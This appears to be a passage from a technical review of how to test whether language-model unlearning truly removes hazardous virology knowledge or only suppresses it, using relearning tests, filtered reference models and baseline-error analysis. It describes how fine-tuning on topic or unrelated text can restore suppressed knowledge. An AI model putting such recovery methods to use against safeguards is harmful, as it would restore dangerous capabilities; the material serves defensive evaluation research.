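In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues ran a much longer relearning test on their filtered and circuit-broken models. They trained the models for 10,000 steps on the collection of biology papers that accompanies WMDP, making two passes totaling 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training better than the circuit-broken ones, and the researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards. Two runs updated all the weights and two trained small add-on matrices, but all used the same learning rate, so a better choice might have taught the filtered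 models faster.

The 305 million tokens are about 3,000 times what Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model needed to reach its target. The results are compatible because one study measured performance on exam questions and the other measured loss on the kind of text used for relearning. The models, topics and learning rates also differed. There is no standard number of tokens that an ignorant model should need, so a token count means little unless a reference model has gone through the same test.

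### Recovery after training on unrelated text

O'Brien and colleagues repeated their test with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of the biology papers. The filtered models' scores on the dangerous-biology questions did not change, while the circuit-broken models' scores quickly recovered.

This is better evidence of suppression than fast learning from topic text. If ordinary encyclopedia articles don't teach these facts to a filtered model, the circuit-broken model must already have held them. The filtered model is an essential control here too, because further training can improve exam scores for other reasons, such as better use of shortcuts.

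The choice of unrelated text affects the result. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) re-examined an earlier benchmark's finding that models recover more when the new text is closer to the forgotten topic. The benchmark used one training pass through each text collection, so models trained on larger collections received more updates. It also measured recovery only at the end of training, although recovery can peak earlier and then decline.

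When the researchers trained on every collection of text for the same number of steps and took the highest score reached during training, related text lost most of its advantage. In a Harry Potter test, meaningless filler text restored about as much knowledge as text about the books. An evaluator who takes the highest of many noisy scores should do the same for the filtered model, because the maximum will be somewhat too high even for a model that recovers nothing.

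They then used TOFU to separate the effect of the new text's subject from the effect of its form. They made a model unlearn ten fictitious authors and checked whether it could still give their full names. Further training on other facts about the same authors often restored fewer names than training on full-name questions about different authors. At one point in the gradient-ascent runs, training on the other facts restored no names, while training on the full-name questions restored names within a few updates. Training on Wikipedia articles may therefore fail to reveal suppressed virology knowledge that training on questions in the style of the test would reveal.

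The unrelated-text test is probably less informative for candidates made by continued training. These models stopped showing knowledge of the topic while training on large amounts of unrelated text, so more of it is unlikely to bring that knowledge back. A candidate could pass this test and still relearn virology from virology papers much faster than a filtered model.

### Models that are harder to teach than ignorant ones

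Glarou and Jaggi measured how many PubMed tokens their models needed at four model sizes. Each ratio in the table is relative to the document-filtered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Tokens for document filtering | Ratio: RMU after filtering | Ratio: token filtering | Ratio: suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 1.34 | 1.26 | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 1.43 | 1.51 | 4.07 |
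| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.40 | 1.50 | 13.53 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 1.47 | 2.16 | 20.36 |

At the largest size, the model with suppression during pretraining needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as the 0.10 million the filtered model needed. This is an improvement for a developer who wants to protect a released model from misuse, though 2.09 million tokens are still only about 0.01% of what the model trained on. But a model as ignorant as the filtered one would have a ratio of 1, and a ratio of 20 is further from that than the ratios of most suppressed models. A model that had never read about medicine would not need this many tokens to learn it. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether the slow learning comes from having less medical knowledge or from the way the model organises what it has learned.

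The starting loss accounts for some of the difference. On PubMed text, the suppressed model began 8.04 nats above the unfiltered model, and the filtered model began 0.21 above it. But the starting loss can't account for all of the difference, since the RMU model began 4.05 nats above the unfiltered model and needed only 1.47 times as many tokens as the filtered one.

The RMU results also show how an obstacle to learning can hide part of what a candidate model has kept. Here the researchers applied RMU to filtered models, which had little medicine left to suppress, and it still slowed relearning by 34% to 47%. When Rathi and Radford applied it to a model that knew medicine, the ratio was 0.67. If RMU by itself multiplies relearning time by about 1.4, that model's remaining knowledge would have given a ratio of about 0.48 without RMU. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different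 filters and training settings.

Ignorant models differ in how fast they learn the topic. At the largest size, the token-filtered model needed twice as many tokens as the document-filtered one, so a candidate with a ratio of 2 is not necessarily harder to teach than every ignorant model. Each model in the table comes from a single pretraining run, and only the relearning was repeated with different seeds, so it is unclear whether a ratio of 1.3 is outside the normal variation between filtered models.

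The image generators in *UNO* relearned a handwritten digit more slowly than retrained models did, but they relearned faces faster. *UNO* treats the slow relearning of the digit as a sign that the unlearning succeeded. That inference is reasonable only if suppression is the sole alternative to successful unlearning.

To find out whether a candidate is slow at everything, an evaluator can calculate a second ratio for a control topic that neither model has learned, such as a language missing from both training sets. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives

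adjusted ratio = ratio on the target topic / ratio on the control topic.

Suppose the candidate takes as long as the filtered model to learn virology (a ratio of 1.0) but twice as long to learn the new language (a ratio of 2.0). If it knew no virology, it should have taken twice as long to learn that too. The adjusted ratio of 0.5 therefore suggests that it still has some knowledge of virology, even though the unadjusted ratio of 1.0 would suggest removal. A long period of further training might well slow a model's learning in general, which is another reason to give the filtered model the same training.

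### Related knowledge also speeds up learning

Fast relearning doesn't prove that the topic survived. A model that knows cell biology, genetics and chemistry has less to learn from a virology paper than one that doesn't, even if neither has read about viruses. So a candidate made from a capable model may relearn virology quickly because of its other knowledge.

The reference model should have the same general competence as the candidate. If knowing biology halves the number of tokens both models need to learn virology, the ratio of the candidate's count to the reference's stays the same. Suppose a model ignorant of virology would need a million tokens if it knew no biology and 500,000 if it knew biology well. A candidate that has truly lost virology but kept its biology would then need 500,000, giving a ratio of 1 against a reference with equally good biology. Against a reference that has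 weaker biology and needs 800,000 tokens, the ratio would be 0.63, and the candidate would look as though it were suppressing virology.

Real filtered models tend to have this weakness. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter removed 99% of the medical documents in their test set, but only 45% of what it removed was medical. Their filtered models were weaker in biology than the unfiltered ones, and a candidate that started as an unfiltered model may well have kept that advantage. Documents on the topic that the filter misses have the opposite effect on the ratio.

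A developer can test how much the difference in biology matters by training the filtered model on more harmless biology until it matches the candidate in that subject, then repeating the relearning test. If the ratio rises from 0.63 to about 1, the difference in biology explains the head start. If it stays at 0.63, retained virology becomes a more likely explanation.

Another check is to test facts that the relearning text doesn't contain. General competence helps a model absorb what it reads, but it can't supply an arbitrary detail that the text omits. In the TOFU experiment by Yoon and colleagues, an answer counted only if it contained the invented author's exact full name. A model that had never seen those names could hardly have learned them from questions about other authors.

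For virology, an evaluator could divide the facts into two halves, train the candidate on text about one half and test it on the other, much as Qian and colleagues did with groups of WMDP questions. Some facts in the second half will follow from the first, so the filtered model's score would rise a little too. Only a larger rise in the candidate's score would be evidence that it had kept its knowledge of virology.

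## How does a poor baseline make suppression look like removal?

Every test described so far compares the model with a reference, so an error in the reference causes an error in the verdict. The direction of the verdict's error depends on whether the reference scores too low or too high, and on whether the evaluator compares scores or learning speeds.

### Which way each error points

For test scores, the direction follows from the formula for the remaining share, (c − g) / (u − g), where c is the candidate's accuracy, u the unfiltered model's and g the reference's. The slope of this share with respect to g is

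−(u − c) / (u − g)².

Whenever the candidate scores below the unfiltered model, the slope is negative, so a reference that scores too high makes the candidate look more ignorant than it is, and one that scores too low makes it look less ignorant.

Suppose a model trained on unfiltered data scores 53% and one that never learned the topic scores 40%, which are roughly the published levels on WMDP-Bio. If the model being tested scores 46%, it has kept 6 of the 13 points, or 46% of the knowledge. But if the filter missed some material on the topic and the reference model scores 45%, the estimate falls to 1 point in 8, or 13%, and partial forgetting looks like removal. If the reference is instead the chance score of 25%, the estimate rises to 75%.

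A baseline that is too low also makes a bad target. If the target is 25%, a model that is ignorant of the topic but scores 40% by using cues and general biology fails, while a suppressed model that can no longer use either may pass.

A poor baseline can reverse the ranking of two methods even when both are compared against it. *FIT to Forget* (2026) fine-tunes a stand-in for the retrained model, then estimates the intermediate baselines by drawing a straight line between two measured models. It argues that any error is the same for every method, so their relative standing is preserved. But suppose the true ignorance level is 40% and two methods leave models at 38% and 30%, which are 2 and 10 points away. Against a mistaken baseline of 33%, they are 5 and 3 points away, so the worse method appears better.

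In a relearning test, a reference model whose filter let through some text on the topic starts out knowing some of it, which raises the relearning ratio and can make suppression look like removal. If the reference is instead weak in general, it learns slowly, which lowers the ratio and makes real removal look like suppression.

*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports an extreme example of a weak model. The model had one billion parameters, was trained from random weights on only 40,000 medical examples, and failed to learn even basic language. As a baseline, it would learn virology more slowly than almost any candidate, because it would still have to learn English.

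If the evaluator uses the same reference for both tests, these errors bias both results in the same direction. A leaky reference favours the candidate, while a weak one counts against an ignorant candidate. Agreement between the tests is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

### Two candidates and five baselines

Two hypothetical candidates, A and B, are both made by further training a model that scores 53% on WMDP-Bio. Candidate A then scores 40% and candidate B scores 26%. The evaluator counts a score within 4 points of the reference as a match, because sampling error alone could produce a gap of about that size on 1,273 questions.

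| Baseline | Reference score | Verdict on A (40%) | Verdict on B (26%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 25% | Keeps 54% of the knowledge | Removed |
| Small filtered model | 31% | Keeps 41% | Below ignorance |
| Early checkpoint | 32% | Keeps 38% | Below ignorance |
| Pre-cutoff model | 34% | Keeps 32% | Below ignorance |
| Filtered model | 40% | Removed | Below ignorance |

The 40% is the strongly filtered model's published score, rounded. The three scores in the middle are invented, on the assumption that these models are weaker than the candidates in general. (The pre-cutoff row also assumes that the topic began recently, which isn't true of virology.)

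Each candidate passes once, A against the best baseline and B against the worst. Suppose the evaluator then trains the candidates and the filtered model on virology papers and counts the tokens each needs to get from 40% to 50%. The filtered model needs 100 million, A needs 35 million and B needs 20 million, which gives relearning ratios of 0.35 for A and 0.20 for B. Both passes were therefore wrong, because both candidates had kept a good deal of virology.

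The four baselines that counted against A gave the correct result, but only by luck. If A had needed 100 million tokens, it would have been a real case of removal, and those baselines would still have counted against it.

Real unlearned models can behave like B. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, made two three-billion-parameter models unlearn facts about celebrities until they answered none of the target questions correctly. They then retrained the models on 10% or 30% of the facts and tested them on the rest. Accuracy rose to as much as 76%. Training on 1,000 general instructions unrelated to the celebrities restored accuracy to as much as 64%.

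The researchers' own unlearning method limited recovery to between 5% and 29%, and they conclude that it erases the knowledge. It clearly did better than the other methods in most tests. But they did not apply the same retraining to a model that had never learned the facts, so a recovery of 14% could be leftover knowledge or what such a model would get by guessing after seeing similar questions.

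### How little ordinary further training forgets

Candidate A lost 13 points, and continued training on filtered text may not cause even that large a drop. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, trained six open models further on educational web pages collected after their cutoffs, using sets of 6 billion and 40 billion tokens. Five of the six improved on questions about earlier news. Their average accuracy on thirteen general tests stayed within one percentage point of the original.

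Individual answers changed more than the averages did. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 went from wrong to right on 26.0% of true-or-false questions about earlier news, and from right to wrong on 9.3%. Because each question has only two options, some of these changes must come from guessing.

Öncel and colleagues think the older knowledge survived mainly because the new text repeated it. About 60% to 70% of the web addresses in their data had appeared in earlier crawls. A virology filter would remove this repetition for virology but not for other topics. Their result therefore suggests that other knowledge would survive the filter, but it is much weaker evidence about whether knowledge of virology would fade.

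Further training does more damage when it includes none of the original kind of text. In *EvoLM* (2025), a one-billion-parameter model gradually lost earlier abilities during up to 50 billion tokens of further training on text from one domain. Mixing in 8 billion tokens of the original kind of text largely prevented the loss. Filtered web text is more like this mixture than like text from a single domain. It contains no virology papers, but its general biology text probably keeps some related knowledge in use.

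A larger survey also found limited forgetting. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compared nearly 30 models before and after various kinds of further training. They counted the questions each model had answered correctly before and got wrong afterwards. Further pretraining on code or mathematics caused low to moderate forgetting (moderate means 10% to 20%), and larger models forgot less.

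Their counts include a correction for guessing. If accuracy on questions with k options goes from a to b, the share expected to change from right to wrong by luck is

(1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − b).

For candidate A this is 0.47 / 3 × 0.60, or 9.4% of the questions. If A had gone from right to wrong on 20% of the questions, the corrected figure would be 20% − 9.4%, or 10.6%.

The correction assumes that a model guesses uniformly and independently each time. Neither assumption is likely to hold on WMDP-Bio. A model that guesses by picking the longest option will pick the same one before and after training, so luck changes fewer answers than the formula predicts. Subtracting 9.4 points could therefore hide some real forgetting.

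Harmon and colleagues also caution that a model that answers wrongly after training may still have the knowledge, but the test failed to bring it out. When they asked a coding model who had been president of the United States, it could follow its answer with code or put the answer inside the code. Some of the modest forgetting in their survey may therefore be suppression.

In *RESTOR* (2024), further training on text with corrupted facts made Llama 3 8B worse at questions it had previously answered correctly. An unlearning method then recovered correct answers from the corrupted model without using any document that stated them, so the further training had evidently hidden the correct facts rather than destroyed them.

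Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, suggest that some models forget so little because they have spare capacity, which lets them learn new text without overwriting the old. They trained models of 6 million parameters on English and then taught them Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on other text. A model that had read 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without losing English, but one that had read 17,000 could not learn more Spanish without losing some English.

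A developer might study forgetting in small models to predict how much a large model will forget. If the small models have read far more tokens per parameter, they will tend to forget more, and the developer's prediction will be too high.

Marek and colleagues also found that a high learning rate speeds up forgetting, but that mixing in earlier text protects what the model already knows. A developer could try to use both effects by training at a high rate on text with the virology filtered out, so that the model rehearses everything else. The developer would then need a relearning test to tell whether the virology knowledge was gone or only harder to bring out.

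### The experiment nobody seems to have published

No published study appears to compare a released model trained further on topic-filtered text with a similar model trained on filtered text from the start. Rathi and Radford's late masking of medical words comes close, but their models were still partway through pretraining.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) has the most similar design. One of its 6.9-billion-parameter models was trained on text filtered to remove discussion of AI misalignment. Others started from an unfiltered checkpoint and received stories about AI systems only at a late stage, and one of these got a further billion tokens after its normal training. But the late stage added text instead of withholding a topic, and the tests measured how often a model chose a harmful action, not what it knew. Pretraining was also too expensive to repeat with several seeds.

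Nobody has reported what happens when filtering begins at the annealing phase. Every filtered model that O'Brien and colleagues annealed used filtered data in both pretraining and annealing. The experiment would take fairly little work, because they have released most of what it needs, including a checkpoint trained on 500 billion tokens of unfiltered text that has not gone through the 50-billion-token annealing phase.

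Running that phase on filtered text would take 50/550 of a full run, or about 1,400 processor-hours, and would cost $2,800 at the Olmo 3 calculation's price of $2 an hour. The unfiltered and fully filtered models needed for comparison already exist. The result would still slightly overstate what developers with a finished model could achieve, because the annealing phase restarts the learning rate.

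### What a limited budget can support

When the ideal reference is too expensive to train, an evaluator can use two references with opposite errors. A branch from an early checkpoint has already learned some of the topic, so a candidate that relearns the topic faster than the branch has almost certainly kept some knowledge of it too. A small model trained on filtered data learns slowly, so a much larger candidate that needs just as many tokens to learn the topic has probably kept nothing that helps it relearn, provided that it learns an unrelated control topic at a normal speed.

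Many candidates will fall between the two baselines. In that case, running the whole comparison at several small model sizes gives an estimate of where an ignorant model of the right size would fall. Never-learned facts can serve as a third baseline for private records or other details that the remaining text doesn't imply, and scoring them takes almost no compute.

The table gives approximate costs for a 6.9-billion-parameter candidate, scaled from the 15,600 processor-hours that one full run took in *Deep Ignorance*.

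| Purchase | Likely error | Processor-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered and unfiltered models at three small sizes | Too strict if not extrapolated | 55 | $110 |
| Branch from 60% of the way through training | Too lenient | 6,200 | $12,500 |
| Full-size filtered model | Depends on the filter | 15,600 | $31,200 |
| One relearning run on 305 million tokens | Depends on the reference | 34 | $70 |

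The relearning figure is based on runs by O'Brien and colleagues, which each took about 17 hours on two processors. Testing a candidate and one reference with three seeds at each of three learning rates takes 18 runs, or about $1,200. Small networks use large processors less efficiently, so the small models would probably cost more than their share of the computation suggests, but they would still be by far the cheapest references to repeat.

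Repetition matters because the evaluator has to know how much ignorant models differ from one another. If n reference models have scores with a standard deviation of s, a further ignorant model should fall within

± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

of their average 95% of the time, where t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With s at 1.5 points, the range is ±7.5 points for three references, ±4.6 for five and ±3.6 for ten. Three seeds are therefore too few for a close comparison, and five are a reasonable minimum. A developer who can afford only one full-size reference could borrow the spread from five small ones, on the assumption that large models vary no more than small ones do.

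The number of questions sets another limit. To detect a gap of d between two models four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

7.8 × q / d²

questions, where q is the share that only one of the two models gets right. If q is 25%, the 1,273 questions of WMDP-Bio can reveal a gap of 3.9 points. The whole gap between the unfiltered and the strongly filtered model is about 13 points, so the test could easily miss a candidate that had kept a quarter of the knowledge. Detecting a tenth of it would take some 11,600 questions. For remnants that small, loss on held-out virology text or a relearning test is a better choice.

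Before judging any candidate, the evaluator should run the same tests on a model known to be ignorant of the topic and one known to be suppressed. The ignorant model can be a filtered model with a different seed from the references. If it fails, the threshold is wrong, as Yang and Yeung found when their retrained reference failed their fixed limits. The suppressed model can be an unfiltered model after RMU or circuit breaking. If it passes, the tests can't detect suppression, and a candidate's pass would mean very little.

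Models with partial knowledge of the topic show how sensitive the tests are. Yang and Yeung made such models by averaging the weights of a model with knowledge of the target facts and a model without it, in varying proportions. Their test accepted a mixture more often the closer it was to the model without that knowledge. The averaging worked because both models came from the same pretrained base. Averaging two separately pretrained models would probably produce nonsense, so for virology it would be more reliable to train a filtered model on a small, measured amount of virology.

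*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) similarly compared an unfiltered model of protein sequences, a model trained without viral proteins, and a "recovered" model, made by training the filtered model on the withheld proteins. All three then received identical fine-tuning, with three seeds each. The measure was the rank correlation between the models' predictions and laboratory results.

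Before fine-tuning, the filtered model scored 0.116 below the unfiltered one on viral proteins. After 3,000 steps it was still 0.063 below, while the recovered model was within 0.001 of the unfiltered one. On other proteins the filtered model was only 0.010 behind, a gap that could be due to chance, so its disadvantage was mostly specific to viruses. The comparison therefore distinguished a model that had learned the topic late from one that had not learned it in pretraining. However, with only three seeds, the gap of 0.063 was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

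The evaluator should fix the thresholds before scoring the candidates, because they may later be tempted to adjust a threshold that a promising candidate has just missed. Yang and Yeung set the rules for their revised thresholds before running the analysis. They also held out a set of phrasings, which they used only once, to check the test on the models with known answers.
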